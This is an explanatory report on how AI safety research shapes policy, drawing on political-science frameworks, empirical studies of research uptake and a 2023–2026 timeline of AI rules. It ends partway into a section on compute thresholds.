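# How AI safety research influences policy, and how its leverage changes as rules harden

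## What it means for research to shape a rule

AI safety research is technical and policy research, done at universities, AI companies, non-profits and government institutes, on how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. From 2023 on, governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom worked on rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Officials had little evidence and few experts, and safety researchers supplied many of the ideas. One was to impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Another was to require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon.

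Working out how much difference researchers made is harder than working out who suggested what. Leverage here means how much a piece of research changes a rule's text or effect, compared with what would have happened without it. People often claim that leverage is greatest early, before legislatures, agencies and lobbies have settled into their roles. Testing that claim requires some vocabulary, most of which comes from political science and predates AI policy.

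### The stages of a rule

Political scientists often divide policymaking into stages. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) follows ideas from the agenda through formal adoption to implementation, and considers adoption successful when one idea beats its competitors and becomes public policy. For AI rules, it helps to separate six stages: getting attention, drafting, adoption, implementation, enforcement and revision.

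Researchers can draw policymakers' attention to a problem by measuring or demonstrating it. A dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, can draw this attention if the result reaches a minister. During drafting, somebody has to define which models a law covers, and the drafters may copy a researcher's definition if it is workable and ready. By the time of adoption, when legislators vote or a president signs, new findings count for less. Researchers can still testify or estimate costs, but bargaining determines the outcome.

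Implementation turns general duties into guidance and technical standards. Technical people regain influence at this stage, because few lawyers can specify what an adequate model test consists of. Enforcement requires evidence about a particular company that can survive a challenge in court. Revision requires someone to find out whether the rule had any effect.

The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review for the US government's scientific advisers, matches studies to stages in much the same way: descriptive work for conditions that need attention, experiments for comparing designs, and evaluations for policies already in force. It also warns that scholars have no generally accepted model of how policy comes about. The stages are useful for classifying research, but real cases don't follow them in order. The European Commission, for example,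 proposed its AI Act in 2021, but public attention to general-purpose AI came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when legislators were already considering the draft. They had to address the issue in a half-finished text.

### Deciding, enlightening, justifying

Carol Weiss, an American social scientist, spent decades asking officials what they did with research. Her distinctions are still the usual starting point.

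Most people picture research influencing policy through instrumental use, in which a study determines a decision. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is meaningful only when compared with researchers' estimates of how much computation existing models had used. An official who changes the threshold because of such an estimate is using research instrumentally.

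Conceptual use is slower. Research changes how officials see a problem, without any one document settling anything. The International AI Safety Report is a likely example. The UK's 2023 AI summit commissioned it, and 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it, mainly to synthesise evidence (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). The report can matter even if no statute relies on it, because a civil servant who has read it comes to the next draft law with a list of risks already in mind.

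Tactical use is citing research to justify a decision already made on other grounds. For example, a legislator might oppose an AI bill because employers in the district dislike it, then quote a paper on the unreliability of model tests. The paper may be sound, and the practice has some value. The National Research Council observes that once one side argues from evidence, opponents find the evidence harder to ignore.

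Weiss suspected that conceptual use, which she called enlightenment, was the most common kind. She wrote that it took "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to influence a decision directly. Her own surveys point the same way. Groff reports that 65 to 89 percent of the policymakers surveyed said research influenced their work, and roughly half of those called the influence strong, but they rarely carried out a study's recommendations. The National Research Council estimated that programmes required to show evidence of effectiveness made up less than 0.2 percent of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. The surveys rely on self-report, and the budget share covers only the most literal kind of instrumental use, so the actual influence of research is probably far from both figures.

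Weiss noted that enlightenment could look like "endarkenment", because ideas lose their qualifications as they seep into government. This is a real risk for AI safety, where a vivid claim about what a model can do spreads more easily than the conditions of the test behind it.

### How a rule hardens

A rule hardens as it becomes binding and precise, gains a body to enforce it, and becomes difficult to change. The first three of these criteria come from the study of international law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades any arrangement by obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (whether the text defines the required conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret the rule, apply it and resolve disputes). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently. Scoring each as high or low gives eight combinations,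 which the article ranks first by obligation, then by delegation, then by precision. Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. In this report, soft rules are voluntary commitments, guidelines and codes that no court or agency can enforce directly.

A rule's hardness is separate from its strictness. Abbott and colleagues point out that a non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty, and AI policy has a near example. In 2024 a group of companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, documents stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In 2025 California made large developers publish such documents by law. The law requires nearly the same thing as the pledge, but a company risks considerably more by ignoring it.

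Cost of change, the fourth scale, is an addition to their list. It covers the votes, time and political effort that amendment or repeal would take. Four AI instruments, placed on all four scales, look like this:

| Instrument | Binding force | Precision | Body to enforce it | Cost of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge (Seoul commitments, 2024) | None in law | Low; each company sets its own danger thresholds | None | Low; the company can rewrite its policy |
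| Executive order (US Order 14110, 2023) | Binds agencies; reached companies through reporting duties | Mixed; an exact compute figure, many open-ended tasks | Commerce Department, for the reports | Low; the next president can revoke it |
| State statute (California's SB 53, 2025) | Full, for large frontier developers | Medium; developers write the content of their own frameworks | State attorney general, with fines up to $1 million per violation | Medium; needs a new bill, though federal law could override it |
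| EU AI Act (2024) | Full, across the EU | Medium; broad duties, details left to codes and standards | European Commission and national authorities, with fines tied to turnover | High; needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and Council |

The executive order is hard to classify because it was binding and contained an exact number, yet a single signature was enough to revoke it. The AI Act combines loosely worded duties with a strong enforcer. Abbott and colleagues consider this combination a common and effective way to deal with uncertainty, and their example is the US Sherman Antitrust Act, a short, vague statute. Under such a law, whoever fills in the detail makes many of the decisions. Some parts of a statute can also be easier to change than others. The Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which extra duties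 apply, through a quicker procedure than amending the surrounding articles requires.

Harder rules are not necessarily better. Abbott and colleagues decline to rank legal forms by merit, and they note that parties often choose soft arrangements where norms are disputed.

### Windows, paths and the dilemma of control

In a 1984 book on the US federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that catch attention, policies that specialists keep ready, and politics, meaning whether those in power have the motive and opportunity to act. Big change needs all three at once, in a "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that most windows close before anyone has used them. Attention shifts in weeks, but a proposal may need to circulate for years among specialists, who soften it until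 it looks workable and affordable, so it has to exist before the crisis. Sustained attention may even depend on officials knowing that a solution is available. Politics can also close a window when the research hasn't changed. At the 2023 AI summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk"; at the 2025 summit, in Bommasani's account, Vice President J.D. Vance announced that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The weakness of Kingdon's scheme is its flexibility. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether its elements can be defined precisely enough to measure their effects, and a window is much easier to recognise afterwards than at the time.

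Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to persist because people and institutions adapt to them. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains it with an urn holding one red ball and one black. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red next time rises from one half to two thirds, but once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw shifts the mix by less than one percentage point. The proportions settle, but nobody can predict where, and the result need not be a good one. Pierson argues that politics is prone to path dependence because people build skills, organisations and expectations around existing rules, because those with authority can use it to entrench themselves, and because politics lacks the competition and quick feedback that help markets correct mistakes. A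 researcher's definition in the first statute resembles an early draw, although elections can interrupt the process. The 2023 US order lasted less than fifteen months, hardly long enough for people to build much around it.

Both ideas favour arriving early, but a technology is easiest to steer when least is known about it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen"; by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this later difficulty to constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

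Collingridge was writing about technologies and Pierson about political institutions, but together their arguments imply that safety researchers may have the most say over a rule when they know least about what it should contain, and that any mistakes they make may last. A rule that is easy to revise would reduce this problem, but it would also be easy to repeal.

### Why influence is hard to prove

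To measure research's leverage over a rule, we would have to compare the rule with what it would have been without the research, which nobody can observe. The people involved are poor judges of the difference. The National Research Council's review concludes that investigators have no access to what goes on in an official's mind when he or she uses a study, and that officials probably cannot distinguish one kind of use from another. Decisions also pass through many hands, and by the time an idea has gone through the long softening that Kingdon described, a dozen people can honestly claim to have contributed to it. Researchers and their funders have a reason to claim more than their share of the credit, and officials have a reason to appear well read.

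The easiest way to measure research's influence on a rule is to count citations. A citation in an impact assessment or a committee report shows that the drafters had the document and wanted others to know it, but not whether it changed a clause. Citation counts also miss most conceptual use, where research changes how drafters think about a subject, because people rarely cite what shaped their general thinking.

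Matching texts gives better evidence of a connection. If a definition in a statute repeats an unusual phrase from an earlier paper, the wording was very likely passed on, but the match doesn't show how. Both documents may have borrowed from a third, or an official may have helped write the paper. A copied phrase may also be in a clause that has no practical effect, and research that kept a bad clause out leaves no matching words.

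Interviews can reveal what documents omit, such as who telephoned whom, which option nearly won, and why a number changed overnight. But interviewees can also misremember events or give self-serving accounts. Weiss's high percentages came from asking people, and a conscientious official would like to say yes when asked whether research influenced them.

Tracing a rule's drafts comes closest to showing that research changed it. The investigator compares successive versions and checks the timing of each change against the submissions and meetings around it. If a threshold first appears in the version that follows a submission proposing it, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. The method depends on access to the drafts. California publishes each amended version of a bill, but the EU institutions publish their opening positions and do much of the final bargaining in private, and an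 executive order normally appears only in finished form. Even a complete record doesn't show whether somebody else would have supplied the same idea a week later. Rejected proposals and cases where good research was ready but no rule followed help answer that question, but accounts of successful influence tend to omit them.

### The main AI rules, 2023 to 2026

Any claim about research's early influence on a rule depends on dates, and rules do not harden steadily over time. In July 2026 the EU postponed duties it had already enacted, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In September the White House turned again to voluntary promises, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

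| Date | Rule or event | Content in one line | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven AI companies promise safety testing before release | Soft |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Developers must report on models trained above 10^26 operations | Binding |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU acknowledge severe risks from frontier AI | Soft |
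| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | A state body starts testing frontier models, without statutory powers | Soft |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Sixteen companies pledge to publish safety frameworks | Soft |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Duties rise with risk and arrive in phases | Binding |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoes safety duties for large models | Never law |
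| January 2025 | Executive Order 14110 revoked | The new president withdraws the 2023 order | Repeal |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Offers developers a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Soft, tied to a binding law |
| August 2025 | AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties for new models begin to apply | Binding |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 signed | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, from January 2026 | Binding |
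| December 2025 | US executive order on state AI laws | Federal lawyers are to challenge state laws; seeks preemption, a federal law overriding them | Binding on agencies |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act signed | Safety duties for frontier developers, from January 2027 | Binding |
| July 2026 | EU Digital Omnibus on AI | Moves duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding, postpones |
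| August 2026 | AI Act, fines for general-purpose models | The Commission's power to fine developers begins | Binding |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Soft |

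## Why new policy issues give researchers a larger say

When an issue first reaches a legislature, few people have studied it, so those who have face little competition. Most arguments that researchers have more leverage early start from this observation. Nobody can observe leverage directly, but the US Congress records whom it invites to testify on both old and new issues.

Connor Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, examined the witnesses at about 61,000 congressional hearings between 1969 and 2021. He counted as academics only researchers at the top tier of research universities, and left out presidents, provosts and deans, who usually speak for their institutions. The remaining 22,747 academic witnesses appeared at 21 percent of hearings and made up 18 percent of the witnesses at those hearings, so they were roughly 4 percent of the witnesses at an average hearing.

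### Measuring how new an issue is

Dye inferred novelty from the wording of hearing summaries because he had no list of new issues. The Policy Agendas Project, a research archive, holds a short summary of every hearing and sorts the hearings into 20 topics, such as energy or defence. Dye used three methods to compare each summary with the earlier ones on the same topic.

The simplest measure counts the words in a summary that no earlier summary on the topic contains. When Congress first discussed cryptocurrency, for example, it had to bring in words like "blockchain". To measure the reuse of old vocabulary, Dye counted how often each word in a summary had already appeared under that topic, averaged the counts over the whole summary and took the natural logarithm. High values mean the committee is discussing the subject in familiar terms.

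Word counts treat "global warming" and "climate change" as different subjects, so Dye added a measure of meaning. A language model turned each summary into a vector of 768 numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. He then compared the vector for a hearing, v, with the average vector, m, of hearings on the same topic over the previous five Congresses, which is ten years:

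semantic distance = 1 − (v · m) / (‖v‖ ‖m‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is near 0 when a hearing closely resembles recent ones and near 1 when it has little in common with them. A hearing on decontamination after the 2001 anthrax attacks scored 1.04, while routine hearings on trade policy scored about 0.15.

Dye checked the measures by tracking them across 625 hearings on the internet, probably the nearest precedent for AI in his data. New words were common in the early 1990s and then became much rarer, while the reuse of established terms rose. Semantic distance fell only modestly.

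Individual scores can still be odd. One of the two hearings with the most new words was about nominations to Department of Agriculture posts, and it presumably scored high because its summary was full of names and job titles. The hearing that scored highest for reused vocabulary was about US military intervention in Grenada, and it was held in the same Congress as the invasion. Words like "military" are common in defence hearings even when the event is new. Such errors mostly make a relationship look weaker, so they are unlikely to have created one.

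The hearings with the highest semantic distance include several on scientific subjects, such as gene therapy, cell biology, short-term weather research and the detection of seismic events. Committees would probably call professors to such hearings whether or not the subject was new. Dye compares hearings within the same broad topic, but a technical hearing can differ from the others simply because it is technical. His two word-based measures are less open to this problem, and their results go in the same direction.

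### Who gains and who loses seats

Dye's regression relates the academic share of a panel, p, to the novelty of the hearing:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × novelty + controls + fixed effects

The left side is the log-odds of the share, and a one-unit rise in novelty multiplies the odds by e^β. The fixed effects absorb constant features of each committee, Congress, topic and chamber, so a committee's lasting preference for professors can't produce the result by itself. The controls cover the purpose of the hearing (budgets, pending bills or oversight), the party of the chair, and the topic's share of all hearings in that Congress. Dye ran the same model for three other kinds of witness. The table gives β for each, with an asterisk marking estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

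| Witnesses | New words | Semantic distance | Reuse of old vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 0.043* | 1.113* | −0.110* |
| Think tanks | −0.048* | −1.044* | 0.074 |
| Federal agencies | −0.046* | −0.796* | 0.082* |
| Congress's own analytical agencies | −0.022 | −0.613* | 0.045 |

The signs in the academic row are all the opposite of those in the rows below it. Academics take a larger share of the seats when an issue is new and a smaller share as it recurs, while the shares of think tanks and agencies grow. If Congress simply wanted more experts of every kind on unfamiliar subjects, think tanks would gain on new issues too. Some of the estimates for think tanks and analytical agencies are imprecise. Dye describes the link between think tanks and reused vocabulary as significant, but his full regression table doesn't support that.

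The effects are small. Dye reports that one extra new word goes with about one percentage point more academics on the panel. Moving from a familiar hearing (a semantic distance of 0.30) to an unfamiliar one (0.62) adds about three points without controls and six with them. That increase is hard to reconcile with the coefficient, which falls from 1.309 to 1.113 when controls are added. The predictions are also for the House Science Committee, where professors are presumably more common than elsewhere. On an average panel, the same move multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which raises academics' share from 4 percent to between 5 and 6 percent. That is a noticeable relative gain, but most witnesses at a hearing on a brand-new issue are still not academics.

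### Why academics are there first

Dye's explanation starts with the years it takes to build expertise. By the time a committee wants to know about a problem, somebody must already have studied it. Nobody can know in advance which problems will reach Congress, and staff time is limited, so every organisation has to guess which ones to study.

Think tanks depend on donors who want their money to change policy, agencies on politicians who protect their budgets, and advocacy groups on members who expect results. For all of them, five years spent on a problem that never reaches the agenda is a loss. A university department judges its staff mainly on original, peer-reviewed work, and a professor can win tenure for research that no legislator ever reads. So academics study many problems, including some that politicians will one day need to understand. Once Congress has held a few hearings on a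 subject, further demand for expertise looks likely, and the other organisations invest in developing it.

The way committee staff choose experts also gives researchers a larger say on new issues. Dye writes that staff quickly search for people who know the subject, then choose among them on grounds such as clarity and political fit. On a new issue the search turns up few names, so even a professor who writes in jargon gets invited. On an established issue many people are qualified, and a think tank with a two-page brief is usually chosen. Dye concludes that pushing academics to follow the current political agenda could weaken what makes them useful.

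He infers all this from who testified, and doesn't measure who had published on an issue before Congress took it up. The pattern for agencies could have another explanation, because their officials usually testify about programmes that their agency runs, and a new issue has no programme yet. That explanation hardly fits think tanks, which can testify on anything.

Testifying at a hearing is also very different from influencing a rule. Chairs choose witnesses partly to support positions they already hold, which would make the testimony tactical use in Weiss's sense, and members often spend their time on speeches. Dye responds that staff absorb the material while preparing the hearing and that the testimony enters the public record. Both are plausible routes for the slow, conceptual kind of influence, but he tests neither. Researchers also reach officials through other channels, such as briefings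 or written comments on a draft rule, where the share of academics may be quite different.

Dye's result needs some care when applied to AI safety. His data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Many safety researchers work at non-profits or government institutes, which resemble the think tanks and agencies that gain seats later, and others work at AI companies, which he doesn't analyse. Taken literally, his figures would give most of the field no early advantage, but his argument depends on what an employer rewards. A non-profit whose donors funded work on AI risk years before any legislator asked about it had much the same freedom as a university department, so by his reasoning it should have had the same head start. It should also lose that head start in the same way, as larger organisations decide the subject is worth funding.

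### What one study does to an open mind

Access is one reason to expect researchers to have more influence on new issues. Another is that people who know little about a subject can learn more from any single study. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose a study estimates the net benefit of a proposed rule at 6 units, with a standard error of 5, which measures the uncertainty from the study's limited data. Two policymakers read it. Both had thought the most likely benefit was 0, and both will support the rule only if they come to expect a benefit of at least 3. The undecided policymaker was unsure of that initial estimate, with a standard deviation of 10, while the sceptic, who had seen many such proposals, had a standard deviation of only 2.

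If both beliefs and evidence follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the revised expectation is a weighted average of the prior belief and the study's estimate. The weight on the study is

w = (prior standard deviation)² / [(prior standard deviation)² + (standard error)²]

For the undecided policymaker, w = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, and the new expectation is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is enough to persuade them to act. For the sceptic, w = 4 / (4 + 25), or about 0.14, and the new expectation is about 0.8, so the same study barely changes their view.

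The sceptic can be moved, but only with much more evidence. For an estimate of 6 to move the sceptic from 0 to 3, the weight on it must reach one half, which requires a standard error of 2. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, that takes a study about six times as large. Seven independent studies of the original size, all finding 6, would also be enough. The undecided policymaker would move to 4.8 after one such study, 5.3 after two and 5.5 after three, so most of the movement comes from the first study published.

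The undecided policymaker is also easier to persuade of a bad rule. If the rule is worthless, a study with a standard error of 5 will still, by chance, produce an estimate high enough to win over the undecided policymaker about 23 percent of the time, but it will almost never persuade the sceptic. If the rule is worth 6, the undecided policymaker will support it about two times in three, and the sceptic less than once in a thousand. Open-minded officials therefore adopt more good rules and more bad ones, which illustrates Collingridge's problem.

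Policymakers may not be open-minded even about a new issue. A legislator who has never heard of a compute threshold may have firm views on regulation in general, or may follow a party that already relies on its own favoured research. The example also holds only if officials notice the standard error.

### Experiments with Brazilian mayors

Experiments can test whether politicians want research and change their minds when they get it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with political leaders from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors have considerable power over local policy, and the national confederation of municipalities gave the economists access to them.

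In the first experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood development programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipalities. Each official held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could exchange some of them for the results of one randomly chosen trial, knowing only its location and sample size. On average they gave up tickets worth about US$36, and more for larger studies.

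Officials who saw the results ended up with a weighted average of their earlier belief and the study's finding, much as in the example above. Larger samples moved them more, though probably by less than Bayes' rule would require. They gave studies from poorer countries no more weight than studies from the United States. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials twisted the results to fit what they already thought, but about a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all.

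The first experiment measured a change in beliefs within minutes, and no one had to make policy based on it. The second experiment addressed both weaknesses. It covered 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016. The economists invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on taxpayer reminder letters, a cheap measure that several trials had shown to raise tax payments, and 37.9 percent of those invited came. The economists surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised the chance that a municipality was using reminder letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent. Beliefs had also shifted among tax officials who had not attended the session.

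Ten points is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but it applies to the mayors who attended. If the invitation worked only by getting mayors to attend, its average effect across everyone invited was about 4 points. Hjort and colleagues also note that the session may simply have reminded mayors of tax collection, or that a recommendation without evidence might have had the same effect. The letters cost little and offended few people, unlike most rules for AI developers.

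The experiments show that leaders can want research and act on it, but they give little evidence about timing. A third of the comparison group already used reminder letters, so the policy was hardly new. Brazil also elects all its mayors in the same season, so the whole sample heard the evidence at about the same point in the political calendar. A randomised trial in the US Congress supports the more general point that access can be built. Crowley and colleagues, in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, found that a formal programme pairing researchers with policymakers changed how much the policymakers valued science, and that the resulting legislation appeared to draw more on research.

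### The start of a term

The political calendar also affects whether research changes policy. Bonargent (2024), in *Can research with policymakers change the world?*, followed more than 500 development economics projects, mostly in Africa and Asia, that the International Growth Centre, a research funder, supported between 2009 and 2018. She checked whether a government had visibly responded by expanding a programme, changing how it operated or commissioning further research.

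Only 3 percent of ordinary projects led to any of these. Projects that researchers designed and carried out with a policymaker were 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to do so. In one of them, economists and the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat tested a new system of environmental audits, and the regulator then rewrote its own system along the same lines. Bonargent treats the gap as an upper bound on the effect of partnership, because researchers who are good at finding partners are probably also good at persuading them. If commissioning more research doesn't count as success, the gap falls to 12 or 13 points and the base rate falls to 2 percent.

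Proposals submitted in the two years before an election were about 10 points less likely to involve a partnership. The drop was 15 points in countries with stronger democratic institutions, as one would expect if electoral pressure were the cause. Partnerships that started in those two years were also about 15 points less likely to produce a policy change. This estimate held up where the ruling party stayed in power, so it doesn't seem to be explained by new parties abandoning their predecessors' projects. Bonargent thinks officials nearing an election have less time, and may care more about having a prestigious name on the project than about using its results.

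The window of opportunity opens early in a government's term, whether the issue is new or old, so a researcher who missed the first debate on a subject can try again with the next government. New leaders also use this period to discard policies they inherited, as happened to the 2023 US executive order on AI within days of the presidency changing hands.

The window matters much less to some researchers. Teams from the top 15 economics institutions formed partnerships throughout the electoral cycle and got results from them. They had money for local staff, long relationships with ministries and sometimes a research unit inside the government, so they depended less on a busy minister's attention. Bonargent's results are descriptive and come from one funder's projects in lower-income countries, but they suggest that a standing relationship can partly substitute for good timing.

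### Where a routine already exists

In American cities, research on established activities had an easier time influencing policy than research on new ones, which suggests that novelty is not the main factor. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, traced what happened to 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with a "nudge unit", a team that applies behavioural science to government. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter asking residents to pay a fine or register a business. The cities had helped design the new versions, cleared them with their lawyers and seen the results.

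Years later, the cities had adopted 20 of the 73 tested ideas, or 27 percent. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 25 percent of the ideas that had no effect or a negative one, 25 percent of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30 percent of those with a clearly positive effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 38 percent in the top third, but that gap could be due to chance.

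Whether the city was already sending a communication mattered far more. In 21 trials, the researchers changed the wording of a letter or message the city already sent, and cities kept the new version in 14 of them (67 percent). In the other 52, the researchers and the city created a new communication for the trial, and cities kept only 6 of those (12 percent). The 118 researchers and practitioners who were asked to predict the gap guessed 11 percentage points on average, but it was 55.

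DellaVigna and colleagues checked the obvious alternative explanations. The gap was about as large for emails, which cost almost nothing, as for paper letters. It remained when they compared trials within the same city, and when they controlled for policy area, seniority of staff and other features. Their preferred explanation is inertia. Rewording a letter that a city already sends every year is easy, whereas a new letter needs an employee, a budget line and a manager who cares about it. When a city dropped a new communication, it nearly always went back to sending nothing.

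They also fitted a Bayesian model like the one above to the cities' decisions. The estimated weight on the result of the median trial was 0.13, almost exactly the sceptic's weight in the example. A version in which cities ignored the results entirely fitted even better. The cities may not have been sceptical, since an official who fully believes a study but has nobody to send the letter would look the same in the data. Where a routine did exist, evidence seems to have counted for more. Cities kept 90 percent of the rewordings that had a statistically significant effect and 45 percent of the others, though with 21 trials those percentages are based on a handful of decisions.

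The same paper also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session on reminder letters was more persuasive to municipalities that already sent letters than to those that didn't. This is weak support, because a different model explained the data about as well. Earlier work offers a stronger parallel. It found that innovations funded by the US aid agency were three times as likely to spread widely if they were delivered through existing channels.

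Sending reminder letters is very different from writing a statute on frontier models, and no city in the sample was debating a new law, so the result fits the later stages of a rule better than the early ones. Before an agency exists, a researcher can help decide what it will do, but there is no office to receive a proposal for a better test of dangerous capabilities. Once an institute runs such tests every month, as the UK's has done in some form since late 2023, an improved test is like a reworded letter. Researchers would then have a steady but narrower influence over rules that have already hardened, because they would be improving procedures whose purpose others had settled.

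### What officials look for in a study

Cities that ignore good results might be short of staff, or they might not care about the results. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked local officials directly. In November 2025 the People Lab, their research group at Harvard, showed 1,713 city and county employees pairs of invented programmes on housing, criminal justice or staff wellbeing. Each description listed 15 features of the evidence, such as effect size, method, cost and political setting, which the researchers varied at random. Officials then said which programme, if either, they would recommend.

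A large effect made a programme 28 percentage points more likely to be recommended than no effect did. The other factors mattered much less. Favourable politics added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics, low cost added 5.7 points compared with high cost, and being able to run on existing processes added 5.4 points.

The strength of the study behind the claim had little effect on officials' judgements. A randomised experiment, in which chance decides who takes part, added only 2.2 points compared with a focus group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Raising the number of participants from 20 to 5,000 added 3.2 points. Officials also rated programmes with large effects as better researched, although the size of the effect was unrelated to the research method. In terms of the Bayesian example, they looked at the 6 and largely ignored the standard error. Hjort's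 mayors paid more attention to sample size, but they saw only two facts about each study, which made sample size hard to miss.

Officials can use rival studies and experienced staff to spot inflated claims about an established subject, but they may have neither when the subject is new. At that stage, a dramatic finding from a weak test of an AI model could influence them as much as a modest finding from a careful test, at least until somebody publishes a better study.

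Effect size strongly influenced the hypothetical choices in the survey but hardly predicted the real ones in the city trials. This is probably because recommending a programme in a survey requires no staff or budget, so the obstacles that stopped real cities mattered little, and the advantage of existing processes shrank from 55 points in the trials to about 5 in the survey. The survey's sample was also limited. Only 0.7 percent of the officials contacted replied, 72 percent of those who did were Democrats or leaned that way, and very few were elected politicians. None of the programmes concerned technology.

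Spohn and colleagues then compared these preferences with what researchers publish, using a language model to classify 15,995 studies and reports from libraries of policy evidence. About 88 percent described their method, but only about 30 percent gave any information on cost, and fewer than 12 percent mentioned the political setting. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is rough, but the gap would remain even with considerable error. A safety researcher who proposes a new test for AI models could narrow it by adding two paragraphs, one on what the test costs to run and one on which existing office would run it.

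## Compute thresholds: how a research estimate became a legal line

A law that applies only to the most capable AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are trained, because some duties, such as protecting a model from theft, matter during training. In 2023 regulators had no test that could predict how dangerous an untrained model would be. Safety researchers proposed measuring the computation used to train it, and within about a year a US executive order and an EU statute both used this measure.

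### Counting the operations

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Each of these steps on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, and the total over the whole run, in FLOP, is the model's training compute. People often confuse FLOP, a number of operations, with FLOP/s, a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 news report, gave the US threshold as 10^26 operations per second rather than in total. A computer that fast would need about 320 billion of the chips in the next example.

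Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a detailed defence of the idea, start with a single chip. An Nvidia A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week it performs up to 1.9 × 10^20. To estimate a whole training run, we also need the number of chips and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they reach in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other:

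training compute = chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

Suppose a company runs 20,000 A100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation. It would use 20,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists a matching outside estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

The utilisation figure is usually a guess, but the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 at 30 percent and 2.7 × 10^25 at 50 percent, so the run falls between 10^25 and 10^26 either way. To reach 10^26 in the same 100 days, the company would need about 93,000 chips. Heim and Koessler also point out that the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so an error of 30 percent equals roughly two months of growth.

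### Why researchers chose compute

The scientific case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how models improve with size. More training compute lowers a model's loss, its error on the training task. Models with lower loss tend to have broader capabilities, and a more capable model can do more damage if it fails or someone misuses it. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

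Their reasons for using it anyway are mostly practical. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so developers plan its compute in advance, and a regulator can learn the figure before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model. Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies bill for chips by the hour and can easily work out a customer's total. Compute is also hard to game. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much worse, but with a given training method, less compute means a weaker model.

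The last reason is that training above a high threshold costs so much that the rule would affect only a few companies, all of them able to afford the paperwork. Heim and Koessler estimated that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

They recommended compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed the line would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although the number of users is also a poor measure of harm.

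### From an appendix to an executive order

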